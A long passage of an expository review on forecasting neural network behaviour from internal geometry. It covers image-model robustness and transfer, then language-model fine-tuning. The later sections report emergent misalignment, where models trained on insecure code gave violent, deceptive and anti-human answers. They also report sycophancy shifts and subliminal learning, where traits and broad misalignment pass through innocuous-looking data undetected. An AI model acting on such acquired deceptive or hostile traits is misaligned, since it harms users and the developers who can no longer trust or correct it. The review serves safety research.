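The experiment used 144 teacher models, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet with one of four architectures (AlexNet, ResNet18, DenseNet121 or MobileNetV2). Each teacher's training included a random selection of image corruptions, so some became much more robust than others. Each teacher then guided the training of three ResNet50 students, one per dataset, which gave 432 teacher-student pairs.

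For each pair, they took three measurements of the teacher's activations on images from the student's dataset. Probing accuracy is the share of clean images that a linear probe on those activations classifies correctly. Complementary knowledge is the share that this probe gets right but a probe on the student's own activations gets wrong. If the teacher's probe classifies 60 of 100 images correctly, and the student's probe gets 50 of those 60 right, complementary knowledge is 10%.

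Robust usefulness measures how well individual activations still indicate an image's category when the image is corrupted. The researchers correlate each activation with a label for each category, which is $+1$ for images in the category and $-1$ for all others. For each activation, they take the 90th percentile of these correlations across categories, because an activation can be useful even if it indicates only a few of them. They then take the median across activations.

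A linear model with these three predictors explained 73.6% of the variance in students' accuracy on corrupted images for CIFAR-10, 81.8% for TinyImageNet and 85.5% for CIFAR-100. Robust usefulness alone explained more than half in each case.

These figures are high, but the predictors aren't geometry alone. All three use category labels. Robust usefulness also needs corrupted images from the student's dataset, so it measures in the teacher much the same thing as the outcome does in the student. An engineer with labelled, corrupted images could train her network on them directly, so the main benefit would be not having to train a student with every candidate teacher.

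Robust usefulness can also change while the pairwise structure that BIRD copies stays the same. Suppose a teacher has two activations with equal variance, whose correlations with a category label are 1 and 0. The median correlation is 0.5. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees can make both correlations, and therefore the median, 0.71, but CKA and everything the student learns from the teacher stay the same. Robust usefulness presumably predicts well in practice because ordinary training doesn't rotate networks at random.

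Overfitting in the usual sense is unlikely, since three random predictors would explain only about 2% of the variance among 144 teachers. A bigger worry is that the predictors mostly separate good designs from bad ones. AlexNet teachers were much less accurate than the others and often failed to pass on robustness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that students average 40% accuracy for a quarter of the teachers and 50% for the rest, with a standard deviation of 2 points within each group. A score that only separated the two groups would explain 82% of the variance but would not help choose among the good teachers.

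Fitting the model on three designs and predicting results for the fourth would show how serious this problem is. Pogoncheff and Beyeler report no test on held-out teachers, so their percentages describe how well the model fits teachers whose results they already knew.

### The shape of each category

Chou and colleagues attempted a harder prediction, because their markers use no images from the new task. They take the activations that familiar images produce in the last layer before the classifier and group them by category. Each category forms a cloud of points, which they call an object manifold.

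To measure how well separated the clouds are, imagine projecting them onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions, as a lamp projects a solid object onto a flat wall. The critical number of neurons, $N_{\text{crit}}$, is the smallest number of dimensions at which a straight cut still separates the categories at least half the time. A small value means the categories are easy to separate. It depends on three properties of the clouds:

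$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}.$$

$P$ is the number of categories. The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly how many dimensions each cloud spreads over, and the effective radius $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the size of that spread relative to the cloud's centre. The utility $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ runs from 0 to 1, and falls when a network reduces the variation within a category without making the categories easier to separate. All three give more weight to the points that matter most for separating the categories, whereas the participation ratio weights all points equally.

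With two categories, a dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 1, the critical number is 10. Halving the dimension alone lowers it to 5, and halving the utility alone raises it to 20. Low dimension therefore helps a network separate the categories it already knows, but Chou and colleagues found that it predicts worse performance on categories the network has yet to learn.

They attribute this pattern to overspecialisation. A network that recognises cows partly by the grass around them can do so with few features, but those features won't help much with other tasks. This is an interpretation, and they note that it still needs a firmer theoretical basis.

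The pattern came from a large sweep of small networks. The researchers trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10, with four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), three random seeds and two optimisers. Every network had over 99% accuracy on the training images and between 88% and 95% on the test images. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe to recognise the categories of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

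Networks with nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed widely on the new categories. Ordinary test accuracy predicted these differences weakly and inconsistently. Effective dimension, utility and the participation ratio predicted them well across architectures, and these measures worked about as well when computed on training images as on test images.

Higher dimension is a sign of better generalisation only among networks that have learned their original task about equally well. A network with random weights has a very high dimension but generalises badly.

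### Testing the markers on published networks

Chou and colleagues then applied the pattern to 20 architectures from the PyTorch library, each available with two sets of ImageNet weights. They predicted that the set with higher dimension and higher utility would do better on nine new datasets. If the two measures disagreed, or either difference was small compared with its measurement error, they made no prediction. Most people would instead choose the newer set, because it is always more accurate on ImageNet.

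For RegNet_X 1.6GF, the older weights have an effective dimension of 11.35 and a utility of 0.935, compared with 9.19 and 0.908 for the newer weights. The rule therefore favours the older weights, even though their ImageNet accuracy is lower (77.04% against 79.67%). The table gives linear-probe accuracy (%) on the new datasets.

| New dataset | Older weights | Newer weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 91.89 | 92.43 |
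| Flowers | 88.28 | 79.22 |
| Food | 72.36 | 68.03 |
| Wild species | 39.33 | 32.68 |
| Places | 44.27 | 43.48 |
| Cars | 53.96 | 40.46 |
| Textures | 68.60 | 67.06 |
| Aircraft | 40.37 | 22.99 |
| Skin lesions | 79.45 | 78.26 |

The prediction was right for eight of the nine datasets, and the older weights were 6.0 points better on average. The exception was pets, where the newer weights did better in 10 of the 13 architectures for which the rule favoured the older ones. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so pets are hardly a new subject for these networks.

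Overall, Chou and colleagues report that their predictions were right 73.02% of the time, compared with 37.22% for choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy. These percentages seem to come from different sets of comparisons. The first is 92 out of 126, or nine datasets for each of the 14 architectures in their results table (they count 15 predictions in the text). The second can't come from 126 comparisons, but it matches 67 out of 180, which would be nine datasets for all 20 architectures. On the same 126 comparisons, choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right 40 times, or 32%.

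That makes ordinary accuracy look even worse, but always choosing the older weights would also have beaten it, as this rule would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The markers' entire advantage over this rule comes from one architecture, WideResNet-50-2, where they correctly favoured the newer weights on eight of nine datasets.

The results for architectures without a prediction are more favourable to the markers. If 67 of 180 is the correct reading of the second figure, we can calculate how often the newer weights did better in each group.

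| Prediction | Architectures | Newer weights did better |
|---|---|---|
| Older weights better | 13 | 32 of 117 (27%) |
| No prediction | 6 | 27 of 54 (50%) |
| Newer weights better | 1 | 8 of 9 (89%) |

We would expect this order if the markers contained information about transfer. But the evidence is weaker than 126 independent comparisons would provide, because eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets and all nine results for an architecture involve the same two sets of weights. Training for the newer sets often included similar changes, such as stronger data augmentation, so the study may partly have measured the effect of those changes repeatedly.

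The predictions failed on the two largest vision transformers. For ViT-L/16, they were right on four of nine datasets, even though its two sets of weights differed the most in effective dimension of any pair in the table. For ViT-H/14, they were right on only one of the nine. Following the rule for ViT-H/14 would have given 59.60% accuracy on wild species instead of 69.76%.

One of the two sets of transformer weights comes from fitting only a linear classifier on ImageNet, and the other from training the whole network on it. In ViT-H/14, training the whole network lowered the effective dimension but improved the features for most new tasks. Reduced dimension may therefore be a poor sign of overspecialisation in large networks already trained on other images, although the smaller ViT-B/16 followed the rule on seven of nine datasets.

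Other geometric measures can replace dimension and utility as markers. Alone or in pairs, these measures, including the participation ratio and the average distance within a category, gave correct predictions 62% to 76% of the time. Some did slightly better than dimension and utility, but each measure leaves different architectures without a prediction, so the percentages don't reliably rank them.

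The forecasts also apply to frozen networks. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on flowers or cars, the older and newer versions reached similar accuracy. Accuracy sometimes rose faster at first with the older weights, so a developer with little time for training might still benefit from knowing which version does better on the markers.

### Corrupted images are a different problem

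Chou and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 images. Corruption such as fog doesn't change the categories, so the original classifier can be used without a new probe. Accuracy on clean test images was the best predictor of accuracy on corrupted ones, though it didn't always work. The geometric patterns varied with the kind of corruption, and they conclude that their finding about dimension doesn't extend to corrupted images.

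A plausible reason for the difference is that extra dimensions can hold information that a network needs to name new categories but didn't need for its original ones. When the network has to recognise a blurred cat, however, an extra dimension may register the blur, which the network needs to ignore. In the earlier example with shape and texture, the fragile student had an effective dimension of 2 and the robust teacher only 1.

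The same geometric measure can forecast how well a model learns new categories, such as flowers, but be little help in forecasting its robustness to corruption. The negative result matters more for the question of behavioural properties, because robustness is a tendency that a developer might want to preserve, whereas learning to name flowers is closer to a skill.

Other measures of geometry might do better. In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) build a graph for each category by linking pairs of images that are among each other's nearest neighbours. They then compute the log-determinant of a matrix derived from the links, which summarises how the whole graph is connected, and a form of curvature that compares the neighbourhoods of linked images. They report that these measures indicate how robust a model is without needing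 labels from the new data, and can help choose among saved copies of a model.

The result of Chou and colleagues may not apply to all geometric measures, because two point clouds with the same dimension can have different local neighbourhoods. But a geometric measure still needs to predict performance on corrupted images better than clean test accuracy does, since developers nearly always have that figure already.

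Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, tested another candidate on 170 pretrained image networks. He splits a layer's activations at random into two halves, $A$ and $B$, and computes the distances between all pairs of images from each half. Geometric stability is the average rank correlation between the two sets of distances:

$$S=\mathbb{E}_{A,B}\left[\rho\left(D^{(A)},D^{(B)}\right)\right].$$

Stability is near 1 if both halves contain the same information about which images are similar, and may be near 0 if one half records shape and the other texture. Unlike CKA, stability depends on the choice of coordinates. When Raju rotated a representation so that each activation followed one of its principal axes, stability fell from 0.903 to almost zero.

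Raju concludes that stability has no consistent link to robustness against image corruption, although redundant information might be expected to help a network cope with damaged images. He compared stability on clean images with the drop in LogME, an estimate of how well a linear classifier would perform, when the images were corrupted. He controlled for LogME on clean images because better networks have more to lose. The correlation was $-0.03$ on CIFAR-100 (95% confidence interval $-0.20$ to $0.27$) and $0.26$ on CIFAR-10, where more stable networks therefore tended to lose slightly more.

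When Raju trained linear probes on random halves of the activations, accuracy varied less from half to half in stable networks. This held for five of six datasets after he controlled for LogME, but LogME was the more consistent predictor, showing the expected relationship in all six. Stability is therefore useful to someone who plans to analyse or remove part of a layer, but it doesn't predict behaviour in general.

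Stability is also distinct from high dimension. The two had an average correlation of $-0.36$. DINOv2, a family of networks that learn from unlabelled images, ranked last of 36 families for stability on CIFAR-10, but first for participation ratio and second for LogME. On satellite images from EuroSAT, it ranked 26th for participation ratio but sixth for LogME. Features can therefore transfer well without high dimension, though the two may often occur together.

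### Does higher dimension improve accuracy?

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, makes a stronger claim, that the geometry of a network's activations causes its performance. The evidence begins with 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 families. Yadav measured effective dimension as the participation ratio of all the images together. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th principal axis of the cloud, this is

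$$\text{EffDim}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

After controlling for the number of parameters, Yadav found that the correlation between dimension and accuracy was 0.746 when dimension was measured on CIFAR-10 images and 0.669 when it was measured on ImageNet images. Dimension therefore accounted for 56% and 45% of the remaining variation in accuracy. High dimension could be a result of accurate classification rather than a cause, because a network that keeps many categories apart will tend to place their centres in many different directions.

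To test for a causal effect, Yadav added random noise to the last hidden layer of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The effective dimension rose, accuracy fell, and the two changes had a correlation of $-0.94$. Across the 52 networks, however, higher dimension went with higher accuracy. If higher dimension itself caused the higher accuracy, raising it should have improved accuracy here too.

The noise changes much more than dimension, and a small calculation shows why dimension rises so sharply. Suppose a layer has 512 activations, with a variance of 1 along ten axes and none along the rest. Its effective dimension is 10. Now add independent noise with a variance of 0.1 along every axis. The dimension becomes

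$$\frac{(10\times1.1+502\times0.1)^2}{10\times1.1^2+502\times0.1^2}\approx219,$$

although the noise is weak compared with the useful variation and adds no information. In Yadav's ResNet18, the strongest noise raised the dimension from 9.8 to 228.8 and lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. In DenseNet121, it added 666 dimensions and lowered accuracy by 75.7 points.

Yadav also lowered the dimension by keeping only the main principal components. ResNet18 lost 0.05 points of accuracy with nine components and 3.02 points with eight. That threshold makes sense for a ten-category task, because the centres of ten categories span at most nine dimensions. The network could lose hundreds of dimensions with almost no effect on accuracy, but it needed the last few to separate its categories. The experiment mainly shows that accuracy depends on which dimensions remain, although Yadav treats it as evidence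 of causation in the other direction.

The relationship also reverses in some language models. Among eight encoders (models that process a whole text at once) fine-tuned to classify film reviews, effective dimension had a correlation of $-0.96$ with accuracy, so applying the rule from image networks would select the worst models. A model with a low effective dimension can be very good at separating positive reviews from negative ones, since that task needs only one direction.

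In a result closer to a forecast, Yadav trained 11 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and found that effective dimension early in training predicted final accuracy before accuracy itself had settled. The networks were few and came from six families, so this could reflect differences between designs. In the final results, for example, DenseNet121 had an effective dimension of 4.2 and 95.3% accuracy, while MobileNetV3-Small had 1.9 and 84.0%.

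### A formula for new tasks on familiar inputs

The theory behind the next result explains why higher dimension can help in one situation and not in another. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2026) considers images that vary in a few underlying variables, such as an object's size, position and angle. A task is a yes-or-no question about these variables, such as whether a chair is on the left. The classifier learns from $p$ labelled examples by taking the difference between the mean activations for the two answers, the same subtraction that researchers use to find steering vectors.

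Assuming that the activations and the underlying variables have a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, they derive the average error over all such tasks:

$$E_g=\frac1\pi\arctan\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2p\,c^2\,\mathrm{PR}}+\frac1f+\frac1s-1}.$$

The correlation term $c$ measures how strongly the activations respond to the underlying variables, and PR is the participation ratio. The factor $f$ is high when the network represents different variables along separate directions and with equal variance. The factor $s$ is high when irrelevant variation lies mostly outside those directions. Raising any of these four quantities while holding the others fixed lowers the error.

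If $c^2\,\mathrm{PR}$ is 0.25, $f$ is 1, and noise never overlaps with the useful directions (so $1/s$ is zero), the predicted error is 21% after 10 examples, 7.8% after 100 and 2.5% after 1,000. If $f$ is 0.8 instead, the errors are 24%, 16.2% and 14.9%, and more examples cannot bring the error below 14.8%. Dimension and correlation matter most when examples are scarce, because their contribution shrinks as $p$ grows. Overlap between variables, or between variables and noise, raises the error however much data the classifier has.

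The four quantities constrain one another, so a high dimension isn't necessarily best when examples are scarce. Wakhloo and colleagues show that the best representation starts with a low dimension and expands as examples accumulate. If one underlying variable has four times the variance of another, the best representation gives it about three times as much variance with one example, 1.5 times with ten, and almost the same amount with 100, so the dimension rises from 1.6 to nearly 2. A developer with a handful of labelled images might therefore prefer a different network from a developer with thousands.

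In a network that locates 12 points on a mouse's body, the formula worked well even though the activations and positions were far from Gaussian. Its predictions were slightly biased but explained 98.8% of the variation in measured error across the network's layers. The formula also predicted how well linear classifiers performed on recordings from macaque visual cortex.

*How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026, Kempner Institute, Harvard) describes the result as a formula for how well knowledge transfers to new situations, which here means new questions about the same kind of input. Wakhloo and colleagues leave test data with different statistics to future work, so the formula doesn't yet apply to a classifier trained on clear photographs and used in fog. To compute $c$, $f$ and $s$, a researcher must also know the underlying variables, such as the position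 of each paw.

### From a correlation to a forecast

The PyTorch test by Chou and colleagues comes closest to a real forecast. They found the pattern in small networks they had trained on CIFAR-10, fixed the direction of the prediction, and then applied it to much larger networks that others had trained on ImageNet. But each prediction compared two sets of weights for the same architecture, and the pattern doesn't hold across architectures. MobileNet's older weights had the highest effective dimension in the table, 13.07, and reached 53.28% accuracy on cars, while the newer weights for ViT-H/14 had a dimension of 8.32 and reached 88.88%.

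The engineer usually has one network and wants to know whether it will still work after a change. From a correlation within its family, she can infer that a higher value is better than a lower one, but not whether a dimension of 10 is high enough or how much accuracy to expect. To predict accuracy from the measurement, she needs results from comparable networks and an estimate of the likely error. If she has to train dozens of versions of her own network to get those results, the forecast may take more work than making the change and testing it.

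A convincing test for robustness would measure geometry on clean images alone and predict accuracy on foggy ones, using an architecture that was not used to choose the measure or fit the prediction. The prediction would also have to be more accurate than one based on clean accuracy. Pogoncheff and Beyeler's 144 teacher networks, of four designs, would suit this test, but their strongest predictor already used corrupted images.

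## Forecasting which traits a language model picks up in training

Fine-tuning can give a language model a trait that nobody intended. Beckmann and Butlin recount that Jan Betley found an example by accident. He had trained a model to write insecure code for another project, and when he asked it how well aligned it was, it described itself as misaligned. His team then trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. The model gave violent, deceptive and anti-human answers to questions unrelated to code, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not give such answers.

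A developer with a new dataset would like a warning about traits a model might pick up before training on it. The forecasts for image models started from finished networks, but here the model with the trait doesn't exist yet, so any geometric forecast has to come from the original model's activations and the training data.

### Measuring training data along a persona vector

A direction in a model's activations could give advance warning of a trait because fine-tuning can have the same effect as steering along that direction. Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Beckmann and Butlin point out that the added weights can learn to add the same vector $b$ to the activations on every input. If $b=\alpha v$, where $v$ is a persona vector, the fine-tuned model is identical to the original model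 steered along $v$. We could then estimate, without training on a dataset, how far it would push the model along $v$.

Runjin Chen's team, who developed persona vectors, did this with a quantity they called the projection difference. For each prompt $x_i$ in the dataset, they compared the answer in the training data, $y_i$, with the answer the original model gives by itself, $y_i^0$:

$$\Delta P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,y_i^0)\bigr]^\top\hat v.$$

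Here $a(x,y)$ is the original model's average activation over the answer, and $\hat v$ is the persona vector scaled to unit length. In the invented sycophancy example, the unit direction was $(0.6,0.8)$. Suppose the training answers have an average activation of $(3,3)$ and the model's own answers have an average of $(2,1)$. The projections are then 4.2 for the training answers and 2.0 for the model's own, so the projection difference is 2.2.

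The subtraction matters because flattering data can't teach much flattery to a model that already flatters users as much as the data does. If the model's own answers also averaged $(3,3)$, the difference would be zero, even though the dataset would still look sycophantic when measured on its own.

According to Beckmann and Butlin, the vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination predicted the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produced in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the traits tended to shift together. When a dataset raises all three, almost any of the vectors will look like a good predictor, so the useful test is whether the sycophancy vector predicts sycophancy better than the evil vector does.

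*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) uses a related measure after training. The researchers run the original and fine-tuned models' answers through the original model, measure the difference between them along a trait direction, and divide it by the standard deviation of the original model's answers. Because one model processes both sets of answers, a rotation of the fine-tuned model's activations can't distort the result. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the text 2.4 standard deviations towards impoliteness, 2.1 towards apathy and 1.5 towards evil.

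Ordinary human advice is probably not that evil, so the direction may partly measure bluntness. The sycophancy direction had a clearer problem. It correctly ranked an answer that mainly pushed back against the user relative to one that didn't push back at all only 57% of the time. A forecast could therefore correctly predict a change along this direction but poorly predict whether the model will challenge its users.

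### What a developer can predict without activations

An alternative is to read the training data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of over 5,000 forecasting questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failings, such as deception and sycophancy. Each question is whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make a particular failing clearly more common. They measured the failings with multiple-choice questions.

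When asked directly, leading language models were bad at predicting whether training on a dataset would produce a given failing. Given one case where the failing emerged and one where it didn't, they assigned the higher probability to the right case between 48% and 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. A more structured forecaster reached 80%. It uses a language model to sample the dataset and score how coherently the data pushes towards the failing and how broadly it pushes towards bad behaviour in general. A logistic regression then combines these scores with how often that failing usually emerges and how often the model already shows it before training.

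The test was fairly demanding because it used new datasets and new models, and the models were stronger than those used to fit the forecaster. The regression relied almost entirely on the breadth score and made little use of the other score. This fits the finding that traits shift together, so a developer may learn more by asking whether a dataset makes a model worse in general than by asking whether it teaches one particular bad trait.

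An activation-based method should have to beat this 80%, but Chen and colleagues couldn't test one on their test set, which includes proprietary models whose activations are unavailable. When they used the forecaster to filter training data, models trained on the filtered data were less misaligned on multiple-choice questions in most cases, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

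Once a developer has trained the model, she has another simple predictor, which is its behaviour on the subject it was trained on. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the trait appeared in answers about that subject and others. They converted each rate to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The converted rates then lay close to a straight line:

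$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted models of different families and sizes, trained with different settings. When one model's rates were predicted from a line fitted to the others, the line explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. Sycophancy was especially easy to predict because its rate was about the same in every subject. However, these forecasts of how far a trait will spread come too late to help the developer decide whether to train on the data.

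The slope $\beta$ depended on which layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. From medical to do-it-yourself advice, it was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If half of the medical answers and 16% of the do-it-yourself answers are unsafe, raising the medical rate to 84% would raise the do-it-yourself rate to about 36% with a slope of 0.63 and about 26% with a slope of 0.37.

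The layer where steering best controls a trait doesn't tell us where training will make that trait generalise. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering with a vector for unsafe advice had the most effect in the middle layers, as it does with persona vectors, but training spread the behaviour most readily from the early layers.

Activations can help with the narrower task of predicting which questions a model will answer badly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on a set of questions before narrow fine-tuning, and used them to predict how well aligned the answers to each question would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation on held-out questions. Some of this may come from the wording of the questions, since one that invites harm is probably easy to recognise from activations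 and also easy to answer harmfully. A language model that only read the questions might predict the answers' alignment just as accurately.

Internal features can also suggest failings that nobody thought to test for. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that differed between the preferred and rejected answers in Dolci, a public preference-training dataset. The differences suggested that training on Dolci would increase sycophancy and weaken safeguards, and models trained on it did become easier to jailbreak. Developers can use such differences to decide what to test, but not to reliably predict what a model will learn, because preferred and rejected answers can differ in many features that never noticeably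 change the model.

### The owl experiment

All the methods based on the text require the data to be visibly connected to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found a case with no visible connection. They told a language model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. It produced sequences such as 285, 574, 384. They discarded any reply that wasn't a list of numbers in a strict format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.

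When asked for its favourite animal, this student named owls much more often than the original model did. It also named them more often than a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no instruction, so training on numbers doesn't by itself explain the change. The same thing happened with other animals and with trees. The version published in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports the effect with computer code and mathematical reasoning in place of numbers.

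Teacher models could also pass on broad misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Language models couldn't reliably detect the hidden traits in the data, and the researchers found no signs of them by hand. The researchers call this effect subliminal learning, and it works only when the teacher and student start from the same model or closely matched ones.

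Since reading the data fails here, this is where we would expect activations to be most useful. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a very simple forecast. They ran the original model on the training examples, averaged the activations at each example's last token, and added a multiple of the average to the model's activations while asking for its favourite animal, leader or place:

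$$\tilde a=a+\alpha\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i.$$

The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the target. The researchers had filtered each dataset so that it seemed unrelated to its target.

| Target | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

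Keyword search and a GPT-4o judge both forecast zero for every target, so the activations clearly contained information that these methods missed. The activation-based forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close to the results after training. For Reagan, the forecast was a modest rise, but training produced a near-total preference for him. Using more data wouldn't have helped, because with $\alpha=2$ the forecast stayed between 17.6% and 21.4% whether it averaged over 4 examples or 256.

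The failure for New York probably has a different cause. Training on ordinary data lowered the rate at which the model named New York even further, to 0.8%, so the drop came from something in the training process rather than the hidden preference. Adding an average to the activations can't reproduce that kind of side effect.

Wang and colleagues also report the best result for $\alpha$ between 0 and 8, whereas a developer would have to choose $\alpha$ without knowing the outcome. The method was less successful at ranking datasets by risk. It predicted that harmless instruction-following data would make Qwen3-14B less safe than programming data would, but the reverse happened. The forecasts are therefore better evidence that a signal exists than of how large the effect will be.

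### A steering vector hidden in the numbers

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how lists of numbers can carry a love of owls. They argue that the instruction acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's outputs. Let $h_0$ be the original model's activations and $h_1$ the student's, at the point where the model is about to start its reply. For number prompts $x$, the two vectors are

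$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[h_0(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h_0(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\bigr],$$

$$v_{\text{student}}=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[h_1(s_{\text{neutral}},x)-h_0(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\bigr],$$

where $s_{\text{trait}}$ is an instruction such as "You love cats" and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ is a neutral one. The teacher vector is the average effect of the instruction, and the student vector is the average effect of training. As training went on, the cosine between the two rose steadily. For students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, it stayed at about 0.1.

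Two vectors can point in similar directions without either causing the behaviour, so the researchers intervened on both. They first removed the instruction and steered the model with $v_{\text{teacher}}$ while it generated numbers. Students trained on these numbers acquired the trait. They then restored the instruction but removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the activations, and students trained on the resulting numbers acquired almost none of it.

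On the student's side, adding $v_{\text{student}}$ to the original model made it express the trait much more often, with no training. To test whether the student needed the vector, the researchers replaced its activations along that direction with the original model's. If $u$ is $v_{\text{student}}$ rescaled to unit length, the new activations are

$$\tilde h_1=h_1-(h_1^\top u)\,u+(h_0^\top u)\,u.$$

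This undoes only the change training made along one direction, and it removed more than half of the trait. The rest must come from changes the vector doesn't capture, and Blank and colleagues don't claim that one direction explains the whole effect.

An invented example shows why filtering the numbers doesn't remove the signal. Suppose adding a vector to a model multiplies the odds that it names cats by 7.4 and the odds that it writes the number 47 by 1.1. The probability of cats rises from 10% to 45%, while the probability of 47 rises from 1% to about 1.1%. Nobody would notice the second change in a list, and a filter for words about cats wouldn't remove it. But a student trained on thousands of these lists can predict them slightly better if it learns to add the same vector, which also changes its answers about animals.

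This complicates Han's view that only the output function carries over. The student does learn by matching outputs, but its training outputs are all numbers, which don't determine its outputs about animals. On this account, a direction that affects both kinds of output determines the ones about animals. A developer could therefore learn something about untested inputs from the direction that they couldn't learn from the training outputs.

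### Which animals a student will learn to love

If the explanation is right, a trait should transfer only when steering with its teacher vector can produce the trait. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals. For each one, they steered the original model with $v_{\text{teacher}}$ and recorded the highest rate at which it named the animal. They also trained a student on the teacher's numbers and measured the student's preference for the animal.

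In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between steering success and transfer was 0.752, and steering also predicted transfer in a Llama and an OLMo model. Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. Steering worked well for peacocks, but the student showed no preference for them after two passes through the data. After ten passes, it named peacocks about as often as the steered model did, so steering correctly predicted that the preference could transfer, but not how soon.

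This is a forecast because the steering test needs only the original model and the instruction. A comparison with the model's existing preferences would make it more convincing, since an animal the model already names fairly often may be easier both to steer towards and to teach.

Geometry alone would have given a worse forecast, because a student can accurately copy a direction that produces no recognisable behaviour. When Blank and colleagues steered a teacher with a random vector, the student learned to shift its activations in a similar way but acquired no recognisable trait. Vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang, which had little effect on the teacher's ordinary writing, also passed to students without changing their style much.

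Transfer also depends on the training procedure. Preferences transferred under low-rank training, but training all the weights didn't raise them above the original level in any of the three models. Transfer also required an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts each weight's step size according to the size of its recent gradients. Plain stochastic gradient descent reached a similarly low loss on the numbers without transferring the trait.

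Blank and colleagues traced this to a small share of the added weights, whose very large gradients dominate the updates in plain gradient descent and mask the weak signal along $v_{\text{teacher}}$. Freezing the tenth of the weights with the largest gradients, and using a single step size for the rest, restored the effect. Another group reports that plain gradient descent can work with careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce this.

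Two developers could therefore start with the same model and the same data, reach a similar loss, and end up with students that have different preferences. No measurement taken only from the original model and the data can distinguish those two cases, so a forecast also has to specify the training procedure.

### When a teacher that loves emerald produces a student that prefers green

A student can also pick up a trait close to the teacher's instead of the trait itself. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured this with a trait-transfer matrix. It has a row for each trait a teacher might have and a column for each answer a student might give. The entry for teacher trait $z$ and answer $z'$ is the average gain in the answer's log probability over ten questions $q$, such as "Name your favorite color":

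$$\mathrm{SL}(z,z')=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(z'\mid q)}{p_{\text{original}}(z'\mid q)}\right].$$

Suppose a teacher model prefers emerald, and its student's probability of answering "emerald" rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, while "green" rises from 2% to 20%. The increase in log probability is 1.6 for emerald and 2.3 for green. Zhao and Zhong found this pattern in a real student of an emerald-preferring teacher, with a larger gain for green than for emerald. A developer who tested only for emerald would underestimate how much the student had picked up from the teacher.

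They repeated the experiment in 30 combinations of model, training method, trait type and data type, with 30 teacher traits in each. In 678 of the 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's. The teacher's trait gained most in the remaining 25%, compared with about 3% if every answer had been equally likely to gain most. In 508 cases, at least one trait from the same group as the teacher's, such as another shade of red, gained more than the teacher's. Gains in log probability can exaggerate changes in rare answers, but the finding also held for the final probabilities.

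These substitutions took time to appear. When the teacher preferred vermilion, four shades of red rose by similar amounts over the first 50 training steps. Red and scarlet then rose more than the others, and by the end red had gained 10.89 relative to a control student, while vermilion had gained only 0.16. An early forecast that the student would come to prefer vermilion would have seemed reasonable but proved wrong.

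### How much looking inside adds

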